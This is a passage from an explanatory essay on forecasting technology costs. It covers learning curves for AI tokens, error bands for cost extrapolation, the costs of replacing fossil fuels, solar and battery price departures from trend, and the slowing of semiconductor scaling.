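A factory can improve its methods while it builds aeroplanes, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed while customers use it. Answering a million questions therefore does not by itself make the next answer cheaper. Operators learn from heavy use, for example how to group requests and keep their chips busy, and developers can train later models on customers' feedback. But the savings from smaller models and shorter reasoning come largely from research done before a new model is released.

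Technologies in other industries have also made significant progress before reaching the market, according to work by Funk and Magee that Lafond and colleagues cite. Lafond and colleagues also describe a study by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen of a chemical company, where costs fell most clearly with experience for products that had their own research projects. Production may have mattered there because a larger market made research more worthwhile. If AI companies likewise spend more on research because they expect more customers, output and cost are linked through expected sales rather than practice. A sudden rise in investment could then lower costs before cumulative output had grown much.

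Copying weakens the link further, because a developer can adopt a published design or distil a rival's model without having served many customers. Du attributes a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese models to the mixture-of-experts design, and finds no significant difference in what the two groups paid for computation. If that is right, a company can save far more by adopting a good design than by doubling its own cumulative output a few times.

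Counting the whole industry's output solves part of this problem, because it treats one company's discoveries as everyone's experience. Evidence from other industries is mixed on how far knowledge spreads. Lafond and colleagues cite research finding strong spillovers between makers of memory chips in different countries, but only mild ones between wartime shipyards. Using an industry-wide curve also still means attributing to production improvements that came from universities or from research unconnected to sales.

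Reverse causation is a problem for AI too, although cheaper tokens may not be its main source. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, finds that a model priced 10% lower is used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. This suggests that falling prices contribute little to the growth of output, but the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. Better models also attract new customers and new kinds of work, so the same research can lower the price of an old capability and raise the number of tokens sold.

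For now, tokens, computing power and research spending are all growing quickly, so Wright's law adds little to a simple time trend such as Moore's law. The choice between them would matter if growth slowed. Suppose the price of a fixed score falls 13-fold a year while cumulative computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and that growth then slows to 1.25-fold. Under Moore's law the price would still fall 13-fold a year, but under Wright's law it would fall only about 1.9-fold. If half of the original log decline came from experience and half from time, as in the wartime data, the price would fall about 5-fold a year.

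## How far ahead can a cost curve be trusted?

A forecast from Wright's law or Moore's law is usually a single line with no margin of error. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how wide that margin should be and tests it against thousands of forecasts for past technologies. Forecast error grows with the number of years ahead, and it grows faster when the record of past costs is short.

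### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average past yearly change in log cost, then adds it to the latest log cost once for each year ahead. Shocks in this random walk model are permanent. If a cost that normally falls 10% a year stays flat for one year, it will be about 11% higher in every later year than it otherwise would have been. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to log costs, so their forecasts return to the line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

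Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes and h the number of years ahead. The variance of the forecast error, in logs, is

s² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, whose variances add up, so five years of shocks have a variance of 5s². The second comes from error in the drift, which is estimated as an average of m changes and so has a variance of s²/m. Forecasting h years ahead multiplies that error by h and its variance by h². The two terms are equal when h = m. When h is larger than m, error in the drift adds more to the forecast's variance than future shocks do.

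Suppose yearly changes in log cost have a standard deviation, s, of 0.5, and the forecast is for five years ahead. With three past changes, the forecast variance is 0.25 × (5 + 25/3) = 3.33, so the standard deviation is 1.83. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or 3.58 in logs, so it runs from about 1/36 of the forecast cost to 36 times the forecast cost. With 30 past changes, the factor falls from 36 to about 11. Even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the factor would still be about 9 because of future shocks.

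These inputs are invented, although the detailed AI price data cover only about three years. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows s. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate s from the same few changes, and three changes give a very poor estimate. Farmer and Lafond account for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which has much fatter tails when data are scarce. With three changes, the band widens from 36-fold to about 2,600-fold.

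Collecting prices more often improves the estimate of s but not the estimate of the drift, because the average change over three years depends only on the first and last prices. With twelve quarterly changes and independent shocks, the band would be about 56-fold instead of 2,600-fold, but even more frequent prices from the same three years would not bring it below 36-fold.

### Testing the formula on past technologies

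Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Like Nagy and colleagues, they made forecasts from every possible past date, up to 20 years ahead, estimating the drift from the five most recent yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, where a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Some of the autocorrelation may be an artefact of averaging, because changes in yearly averages of a random walk are autocorrelated even when the underlying shocks are not.

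In their correction, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year. For long horizons and long records, this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). They set θ at 0.63, which nearly doubles the variance. The table shows how each adjustment changes the invented example.

| 95% band, five years ahead, s = 0.5 | 3 past changes | 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 36-fold | 11-fold |
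| With autocorrelation (θ = 0.63) | 84-fold | 22-fold |
| Basic formula, with s estimated from the same data | about 2,600-fold | 12-fold |

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors. Their direct estimates of θ from the cost records averaged only about 0.25, which fitted the errors significantly worse. The close match at 0.63 is therefore weak evidence that autocorrelation is the true cause of the errors. The higher value may also compensate for other faults in the model, such as trends that change over time. It is still useful as an allowance for error because one value of θ works across all 20 horizons.

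Forecasts improved steadily as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes. If trends had often changed direction, older data would have made the forecasts worse. At the longest horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than predicted, but the difference was not significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at an average log rate of 0.84 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The cost of transistors fell at 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and for milk both figures were about 0.02. An s of 0.5 is therefore plausible for a fast-moving technology. But Roodman's average rate for AI, 2.54, is three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, so the tests include no technology that improved as fast as AI.

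The method gives more useful answers when the price record is longer and less volatile. By 2013, the record for solar panels had 33 yearly changes and an s of 0.15. If the price kept falling 10% a year, it would go from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 15 cents in 2030. The 95% band, corrected for autocorrelation, runs from about 2 cents to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

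The same calculation can compare two technologies. If a rival to solar starts at a third of solar's price and its price has no trend, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. If the rival's price were more volatile, that date would not change, but solar would be more likely to become cheaper much earlier or much later.

### Errors in experience curves

Farmer, Lafond and five others extended the method to Wright's law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using data on 51 technologies. In their version, the change in log cost depends on the growth of cumulative output and a random shock. If output grows at a steady rate, the error formula is the same as before.

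If cumulative output grew steadily in the past and then starts to grow twice as fast, an error in the learning rate has twice the effect on the forecast, and the h²/m term in the formula becomes four times as large. In the invented example with three past changes, the band would widen from 36-fold to about 430-fold. A cost forecast that assumes a sudden expansion is therefore less certain than one that assumes growth will continue as before. Irregular growth in the past narrows the band, because it makes the learning rate easier to estimate.

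Wright's law again did only slightly better than Moore's law. For solar panels, the two laws predicted almost identical declines, at log rates of 0.1209 and 0.1213 a year. The error formula treats future output as known, so the margin of error on a real forecast would be wider.

### Curves against expert judgement

The main alternative to extrapolation is expert elicitation, a structured survey that asks specialists for a range of likely costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They compared forecasts starting from earlier years, including some based on Wright's law and Moore's law, with actual costs in 2019.

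The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved. Both approaches predicted costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. In forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models' ranges, so the experts seem to have been overconfident as well as too pessimistic.

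The comparison covers at most ten years, and the six results are not independent. Meng and colleagues think widespread policies and market changes probably lowered costs across the whole energy sector. If the six forecasts missed for that shared reason, they are closer to one failure than to six. The researchers also caution against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

Other evidence also suggests that experts were too cautious about renewable energy. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that when researchers repeated a 2015 survey of wind-power specialists about five years later, the expected cost in 2050 was 50% lower. Experts may be cautious partly because, as the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall within ten years.

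Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that, for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Nuclear costs were rising while solar and wind costs were falling, so in each case the experts expected less change than happened.

Asking experts about a technology's design may be more promising than asking them about its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which specialists rate how complex each component is and how much customisation it needs. Researchers then assign learning rates from technologies with similar designs. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. This is encouraging for technologies with no cost history, but three cases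 are few, and a wide range can overlap with actual costs without being very informative.

### Forecasting the cost of replacing fossil fuels

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) is the most ambitious application of these methods. It estimates what the world's energy system would cost up to 2070 if it stopped using fossil fuels by about 2050, stopped by about 2070, or continued to rely on them.

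"Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition" uses Wright's law with random shocks for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water). For coal, oil and gas, whose inflation-adjusted prices have shown no long-run trend in 140 years, it uses a model in which prices drift back towards an average. It simulates many possible futures and adds up the costs of each scenario, discounting later spending.

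The fast transition is cheaper than continuing with fossil fuels in about 80% of the simulations. The expected saving is about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%. This conclusion does not require precise forecasts of each technology, because a wide margin of error matters less when most of the outcomes within it lead to the same decision. For example, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, but even the top of that range is fairly cheap.

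Way and colleagues contrast their approach with the large energy models that inform climate policy. In one collection of 2,905 projections from such models, the cost of solar power systems was projected to fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and no projection had it falling by as much as 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection. The projected costs may have been too high partly because many of the models set a floor below which costs could not go. Real costs later fell below several of these floors. Way and colleagues use no floors because they know of no evidence for them. Gambhir thinks prices could still hit floors, for example because of shortages of key materials.

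The 80% figure also depends on how fast the world builds the new technologies, which the study assumes rather than forecasts. That pace may be harder to predict than cost. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) criticises several recent models, including one that forecasts how fast solar and wind power will spread, for problems such as fitting past data too closely and selecting data in a biased way.

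Another objection is to using a single learning curve for the whole world. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of electrolysers, finds that the same learning rate can produce very different forecasts, depending on whether experience in one region or with one design lowers costs in others. The error formula accounts for shocks and a badly estimated learning rate, but not for errors in the model's structure. This omission matters most for electrolysers, whose cost history is short and volatile. Way and colleagues' forecasts for them were also the least accurate on past data.

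Forecast errors can also be correlated across technologies. If solar, wind and batteries all cost more than forecast for the same reason, their total cost will be higher than independent errors would suggest. Meng and colleagues recommend that future models account better for such correlations. In *Crystal ball to foresee energy technology progress?*, a commentary on their work, Trutnevyte, Zielonka and Wen (2022) credit the study with reopening the discussion about using probabilities in energy modelling.

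### The technologies that drop out of the data

All these tests rely on technologies with long, tidy cost records, and most of those technologies succeeded. A product that fails after four years rarely leaves a useful price series. Researchers are also more likely to publish an experience curve when costs fall smoothly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* takes most of its data from such published curves and acknowledges that they probably have "a strong sample bias".

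Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 of the remaining 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn, because they showed no significant improvement. If none of the 66 had really been improving, only about 7 would have passed this test by chance, so luck cannot explain why 53 did. But the researchers applied the test to each technology's whole record, including the years that the forecasts were supposed to predict. A technology whose cost fell for six years and then climbed back would probably have failed, and the results would have left out one of the worst forecasting errors.

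Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held when they removed half the technologies at random. That check cannot detect this kind of bias, because each random half comes from the same selected group.

Another weakness of the sample is that many of its chemical records end just before the oil crisis of 1973, because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Oil was the main raw material for many of these chemicals, so longer records would probably have included some sharp breaks in the trend.

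Way and colleagues write that for the "vast majority" of technologies, inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant. Their method is meant for the minority that improve, so the forecaster has to decide which group a technology belongs to. That is fairly easy for solar panels after several decades of falling prices, but much harder for a technology with three years of data. For a young technology, a margin of error based on past successes is probably too narrow, because it leaves out many of the cases where early progress stopped. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) calls for more comprehensive data collection, which would improve these estimates most if it included the technologies that stalled.

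## Why did solar and battery prices depart from their learning curves?

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have both become more than 90% cheaper over a few decades, and people often cite them as evidence that learning curves work. But prices for both stalled or rose in some years, and solar prices fell much faster than their curve implied in others. Four causes explain most of these departures: an essential input became scarce, manufacturers' profit margins rose or fell, material costs limited how far prices could fall, or the product the curve tracked was no longer the main part of what buyers paid for.

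### The silicon shortage of 2005 to 2008

A solar panel, or module, is a set of cells made from thin wafers of polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a typical module cost $29.07 per watt of capacity to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. It cites a learning rate of about 20% since the 1970s.

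Between 2001 and 2012, a 20% fall in price with each doubling of capacity seems to fit almost perfectly. The world's solar capacity grew from a little under 2 gigawatts to about 100, or roughly six doublings, and six falls of 20% would take the price from $4.08 to $1.07.

Solar module prices stayed near $4 a watt until 2008, even though cumulative capacity was doubling about every two years. Solar manufacturers had long relied on wafers that the computer chip industry rejected, but around 2006 their demand for polysilicon overtook the chip industry's, and supply ran short. Polysilicon had cost $36 a kilogram in 2001, but the spot price passed $400 in 2008.

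According to Kavlak and colleagues, silicon accounted for 56 cents of the $4.08 in 2001. If its price had doubled, the extra 56 cents would have cancelled about two-thirds of the saving that a 20% learning rate implies for one doubling of output. Many manufacturers paid much less than the spot price because they had long-term contracts, but the increases were still large enough to offset several years of progress elsewhere.

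High prices then led polysilicon producers to expand quickly. By 2012 polysilicon cost about $26 a kilogram and modules sold for less than $1 a watt. Solar capacity had doubled about 2.7 times since 2008, which, according to the learning curve, should have lowered the module price only to about $2.20 a watt. A curve fitted to the shortage years would have given a learning rate near zero, while one fitted to the next four years would have given a rate of at least 40%.

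### What made modules cheaper?

Kavlak and colleagues wanted to know what lay behind the curve, so they wrote an equation for the cost of a module:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (power output × yield)

Yield is the share of production without defects. Factory costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, and the equation assumes that they fall by about 17% per module when a factory doubles in size. The researchers entered values for 1980, 2001 and 2012 into the equation, then calculated how much the change in each variable contributed to the fall in cost.

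| Cause | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer defects | 7% | 7% |

The remainder comes from other changes in factory costs. Silicon's price accounts for only 3% of the fall after 2001 because the comparison starts before the shortage and ends after it.

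Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 7% of the fall over the whole period to learning by doing, or practice on the production line. They attribute 59% to research and development and 22% to economies of scale. They also estimate that policies to expand the market, such as subsidies for solar power, led to about 60% of the fall. That estimate assumes that private companies did half of the effective research, and that they did it because the market was growing.

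An earlier study by Gregory Nemet (2006) also found that learning by doing had a limited effect, but it attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8% in the newer study. Much of this gap arises because Nemet assumed that every cost fell as factories grew, while Kavlak and colleagues applied economies of scale only to costs other than materials. The split between causes is therefore less certain than the table suggests, although Nemet's later case study, *Solar Photovoltaics*, also concludes that no single factor dominated.

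Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that this kind of accounting leaves out chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Even if the accounting is correct, it shows which changes lowered the cost but not why they happened when they did.

The breakdown is useful to forecasters mainly because it shows that each source of savings has its own limit, which a fitted learning curve does not show. Yield had reached 95% by 2012, so eliminating every remaining defect would save only another 5%. The typical factory had grown 75-fold since 2001, and according to the equation, another tenfold increase would cut the 2012 cost of a module by about 16%.

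### From a second shortage to prices below cost

Polysilicon became scarce again in 2021 and 2022. Its price rose from less than $10 a kilogram in mid-2020 to nearly $40 in the second half of 2022, and module prices rose from about 20 cents a watt to about 27. Modules by then needed less than 3 grams of polysilicon per watt, so a rise of $30 a kilogram added around 8 cents a watt, enough to explain the whole increase in module prices.

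Manufacturers then built far more production capacity than the market needed. By 2024 modules sold for about 10 cents a watt, less than many companies spent making them, and several of the largest Chinese manufacturers reported heavy losses. The world's installed solar capacity had not quite doubled since 2022, so the learning curve implied that prices would fall by less than 20%, but they fell by more than 60%.

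Some of that drop came from cheaper silicon and better modules, but much of it came from lower profits. Kavlak and colleagues therefore study costs instead of prices. If a module costs 12 cents a watt to make, its price can fall from 15 cents to 10 without any technical progress. But manufacturers cannot keep losing 2 cents a watt indefinitely, so the trend that produced the loss is a poor guide to prices over the next few years.

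### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Solar forecasters have more often expected too little progress than too much. According to *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, studies based on learning curves and expert surveys had expected modules to reach $1 a watt in about 2030, 18 years later than they did. Those studies seem to date from around the time of the silicon shortage, so high prices in their data may partly explain the error. Richard Swanson correctly predicted in 2006 that the price would fall below $1 in 2012.

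Even researchers who understood solar technology well underestimated how far its cost could fall. Nemet's case study describes solar power as still too expensive for wide use without substantial improvement. Kavlak and colleagues tested a scenario in which factories grew tenfold, defects disappeared and every other variable in the cost equation improved by 25%. In that scenario, the cost of a module fell to 44% of its 2012 level, or about 48 cents a watt. They presented this as an illustration, not a forecast, but by 2020 actual prices were less than half that amount.

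The large energy models that Way and colleagues examined made the same kind of error for whole solar power systems.

### The module and the installed system

Besides the modules, a solar customer has to pay for an inverter (which converts the current for household use), mounting, wiring, labour, permits and the installer's sales costs. Many of these costs depend on local wages and rules, and they have fallen more slowly than module prices. In the United States, a rooftop system typically costs several dollars a watt, of which the modules account for a few tens of cents.

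Suppose a solar installation costs $6 a watt, including $2 for modules. If modules become 90% cheaper and everything else becomes 30% cheaper, the installation costs $0.20 + $2.80 = $3 a watt. The customer's price has only halved, even though modules stayed on their learning curve. Even free modules would reduce that $3 by only another 7%.

More efficient modules can reduce some of the other costs. They produce more power from the same roof, so the customer needs fewer modules, less mounting and less labour per watt. An efficiency gain therefore saves more than an equal cut in the module's price, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a permit.

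The cost of solar electricity also depends on interest rates, sunshine and access to the grid. *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026), a press release from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, reports that this cost rose in 2025 and attributes higher costs for solar and wind to supply-chain constraints, poorer resources and market reforms in China. Solar modules were nevertheless very cheap at the start of 2026.

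### Battery prices from 2010 to 2026

BloombergNEF also surveys the price of lithium-ion battery packs every year. A chart by McKerracher, the firm's head of clean transport, shows the average falling from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2010 to $108 in 2025, a decline of about 16% a year.

The average price of a battery pack rose for the first time in 2022, by 7% to $151 per kilowatt-hour, mainly because lithium became more expensive. A tonne of lithium carbonate, the form in which much of the metal is traded, cost about 50,000 yuan in China at the start of 2021 and nearly 600,000 in November 2022. A battery needs roughly 0.6 kilograms of it per kilowatt-hour, which would have cost about $50 at the peak price, or a third of the average pack price.

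Lithium then became much cheaper and manufacturers added capacity. The average pack price fell to $139 in 2023, $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

The last of those falls happened while lithium and cobalt were getting more expensive. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the fall to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to cheaper battery chemistry. Existing mineral stocks probably helped too. The International Energy Agency (IEA) said manufacturers still had minerals they had bought at lower prices, and warned that costs could rise as those stocks ran down.

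The average price of a battery pack rose 5% in 2026, after adjusting for inflation, to $117 per kWh, according to BloombergNEF's latest survey, published on 1 December (Joule Post, *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh*, 2026).

| Type of pack or region | Price per kWh, 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All packs | $117 | +5% |
| Racks for stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| Electric car packs | $104 | +2% |
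| China | $88 | +2% |
| Europe | $130 | −4% |
| North America | $145 | +16% |

The main cause was unexpectedly strong demand for grid storage batteries, especially in China, while material prices were also rising. Huang (2026), in *Rising lithium battery material prices trigger widespread inflation*, reported in June that the price increases had undermined the usual assumption that the industry has overcapacity.

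Taxes and tariffs added to the rise. Kothari points out in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that the survey price includes tariffs and transport. Prices rose 16% in North America, which had new tariffs and more local production, but fell in Europe, where buyers had better access to cheap Chinese batteries. Manufacturers had not become worse at making batteries, so most of the 16% rise is weak evidence about technical progress.

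The 5% rise left the average pack price about 25% above trend, because packs would have cost about $93 if the average had fallen by its usual 16%. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reports that BloombergNEF had expected a fall of 3%, to $105. Adjusted for inflation, that forecast was about 8% too low, even though it covered only one year ahead and came from the firm that runs the survey.

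BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027, and some evidence already supports this. In *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lu (2026) quotes Tian Qingjun, an executive at the energy company Envision. Tian says that lithium carbonate has fallen from a high of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, enough to cut the cost of a storage system by at least 15%. At 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour of storage, the drop saves about 78 yuan ($11) per kilowatt-hour, so his estimate is plausible.

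Buyers may not get all of that saving. Tian expects manufacturers to keep some of it as profit. China is also due to end its export tax rebate on batteries in January 2027 and raise its new consumption tax on them from 2% to 4% that September.

Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply, told Kothari that steep price falls are typical of young industries, and that supply, demand and policy matter more from year to year as an industry matures. The firm still expects prices to fall over the long term, but more slowly. This is reasonable, although one difficult year is not enough to tell a slower trend from a temporary shortage, and solar prices seemed just as stalled in 2008.

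### Do materials set a floor?

Wright's law has no lower limit, so a forecaster who assumes enough doublings can predict a battery that costs less than the metals in it. Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning only buys you so much*, set out to fix this. They studied packs that use NMC, a material containing nickel, manganese and cobalt, and split the price in two:

pack price = materials cost + (initial pack price − initial materials cost) × (output / initial output)⁻ᵇ

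A battery's price can be modeled with two equations. In the first, the part of the price above the cost of the active materials falls by 16.5% each time cumulative output doubles. In the second, the cost of processing those materials falls by 3.5% per doubling, but the materials can't cost less than the raw minerals in them.

In the model, active materials made up 12% of the price of a battery pack in 2015 and about half by 2030. For a $100 pack with $12 of materials, doubling output saves 16.5% of the other $88, so the price falls by about 14.5%. With $50 of materials, the same doubling lowers the price by only about 8%, so the curve flattens even though manufacturers are still learning at the same rate.

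Hsieh and colleagues predicted that an NMC pack would cost about $124 per kilowatt-hour in 2030, in 2017 dollars, with a range of $93 to $140. An ordinary learning curve fitted to the same data gave $77. When they applied two earlier models to their own forecast of output, both implied prices below the cost of the materials. They concluded that NMC batteries were unlikely to reach $100, the price at which they expected electric cars to compete with petrol cars without subsidies.

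So far, the simple curve has done better. The model predicted $143 for 2025, but the average pack that year cost $108, or about $82 in 2017 dollars. That average covers all types of battery, so it does not directly test the NMC forecast, but it shows that the floor did not stop batteries as a whole from getting cheaper.

The floor depended on mineral prices that were also extrapolated. Cobalt had risen from $25 a kilogram in early 2016 to more than $90 in March 2018. The main forecast left out the sharpest increases but still assumed that cobalt would rise by $13.30 a kilogram every year after 2016, reaching about $210 by 2030, more than twice its 2018 level. With minerals at their 2016 prices, the model gives $93 instead of $124, which Hsieh and colleagues considered "quite unlikely".

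Manufacturers also moved back towards lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt. Hsieh and colleagues knew that LFP was cheaper, but when they wrote, Chinese carmakers were moving away from it because NMC stores more energy for its weight. The average LFP pack cost $88 in 2026. They did call for cheaper chemistries, so they were wrong less about the existence of a price floor than about how soon manufacturers would find a way around it.

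LFP batteries still need lithium, so there is still a floor, though a lower one. Sodium-ion batteries, which use no lithium, could lower it again. BloombergNEF first included them in its survey in 2026, reporting $80 per kilowatt-hour for a Chinese cell and $58 for an LFP cell. At those prices, few buyers would choose sodium to save money, but another jump in the price of lithium could change that.

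### When a better battery counts as a cheaper one

The price per kilowatt-hour doesn't account for size or weight, although a small, light battery is more useful in a phone or a car than a bulky one with the same capacity. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) measured how much this matters. They combined 90 data series on lithium-ion cells and found that the real price per kilowatt-hour had fallen about 97% since the cells went on sale in 1991.

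They then defined the service a cell provides as its capacity multiplied by its energy density, the energy it stores per litre. The adjusted price is therefore the price per kilowatt-hour divided by the density. The best cells went from about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 to more than 700 in 2018, so the adjusted price fell clearly further than the unadjusted one.

| All cell types, 1992–2016 | Price per kWh | Adjusted for energy density |
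|---|---|---|
| Fall per year | 13% | 17% |
| Learning rate | 20% | 27% |

The adjusted figures assume that doubling the density is worth as much to a buyer as halving the price. Ziegler and Trancik chose this weight because they lacked data on buyers' preferences, and they acknowledge that any choice would have been arbitrary. If density counted half as much, the annual fall would be about 15%. A hedonic regression would instead estimate the weight from market prices. The density series also follows nearly the best cells available each year, while the price series is an average, so the adjustment could be too large if typical cells improved more slowly than the best ones.

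Density matters much less for stationary grid batteries. Ziegler and Trancik suggested that these might get cheaper faster because engineers could concentrate on cost. Storage racks were the cheapest type of pack in BloombergNEF's 2026 survey, even after a 23% price rise.

Price per kilowatt-hour leaves out energy density, so it understated battery progress before 2016. Since the return to LFP, it may have overstated progress, at least for cars. LFP stores less energy for its weight, so some of the recent fall in the average price comes from carmakers accepting heavier batteries.

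The average price also depends on which products people buy. In a hypothetical market, storage racks make up 30% of capacity in 2025 and electric car packs make up the rest. At the survey's prices, the average would have risen 7% in 2026 if the mix had stayed the same. If racks had grown to 40% of capacity, it would have risen only 5%, because racks are cheaper.

The estimated learning rate also depends on the years chosen. Ziegler and Trancik calculated a rate for every period of seven years or more between 1991 and 2016, and got a wide range of results from a single set of prices. Published estimates of the learning rate ran from 14% to 30%. Simple projections from the price data behind those estimates had battery cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour as early as 2009 or as late as 2027.

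As with solar modules, a drop in the price of battery packs saves the customer proportionally less as other costs make up more of the total. Joule Post reports that a large storage unit, the Tesla Megapack 3, costs about $278 per kilowatt-hour before installation, because the price includes the inverter, cooling, controls and software. If its battery racks cost the global average of $89 per kilowatt-hour, halving their price would lower the cost of the unit by about 16%. According to Energy-Storage.news, complete storage systems cost an average of $101 per kilowatt-hour in China in 2024 and $236 in the United States, so a buyer's location can affect the price more than several years of progress in cells.

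### How long does each kind of departure last?

The four causes affect a forecast for different lengths of time, and different evidence can reveal them.

| Cause | What usually ends it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce input | New supply, often within two to four years | Input price × amount used per unit |
| Swinging margins | Factory closures after losses, new competitors after high profits | Manufacturers' accounts |
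| A materials floor | A new design or chemistry | Materials as a share of the price |
| Other costs dominate the bill | Cheaper installation, permits or equipment | The product's share of the total bill |

Shortages often raise profit margins at first and lower them later. High silicon prices attracted investment in the late 2000s and again after 2021, and the new factories helped push module prices below the learning curve. So when prices stall during a shortage, forecasters should allow for an unusually steep fall afterwards.

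Farmer and Lafond's random walk treats every shock as permanent, which does not suit these cases well. The shortage raised solar module costs only temporarily, and by 2012 those costs were back where a 20% learning rate would have put them. A floor set by the cost of materials, in contrast, keeps flattening the curve until someone changes the design.

Forecasters could have predicted some of these changes. Over many years, materials make up more of a battery's price and modules make up less of a solar installation's cost, so anyone with a breakdown of costs can estimate when the old curve will stop being useful. The timing of shortages and price wars is much harder to predict.

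## Why did semiconductor cost trends slow or reverse?

Chip prices, like those of solar panels and batteries, rise in shortages and fall in gluts. But the long decline in the cost of computing also depended on shrinking transistors, the switches in a chip, and two benefits of smaller transistors weakened. Clock speeds stopped rising in about 2004, and from about 2012 many chip designers said that newer transistors were no longer cheaper.

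### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had been doubling every year, and he predicted that it would keep doing so for a decade. Below that number, too few components shared the cost of handling and packaging the chip, and above it, defects ruined too many chips. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

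A count of components is not yet a cost. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, makes the connection with an identity, simplified here:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing technology made the smallest features about 30% shorter in each direction, so a transistor needed about half the area (0.7 × 0.7). Processing costs per square millimetre rose only slowly over the long run, because manufacturers occasionally reduced them by moving to larger silicon wafers. If those costs are constant, a new generation every three years lowers the cost of a transistor by 21% a year. When generations began to arrive every two years in the mid-1990s, that rate rose to nearly 30%.

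Cheaper transistors are only useful if the chip can run them. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. A transistor 30% shorter could switch about 40% faster on half the power. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them all 40% faster without using more power. It could do 2.8 times as much switching, so the cost of each operation could fall by 64% per generation while the cost of each transistor fell by 50%.

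### Why clock speeds levelled off

Dennard scaling broke down in the early 2000s. Higher clock speeds began to need disproportionately more power, and ordinary cooling could not remove the heat. Intel's fastest chips stayed at or below about 4 gigahertz for more than a decade.

As a result, performance improved much more slowly. According to Flamm, Intel desktop processors improved by 58% a year on SPEC's tests of everyday computing between 1995 and 2000, by 33% a year from 2000 to 2004, and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. The time it took performance to double rose from 18 months to more than four years.

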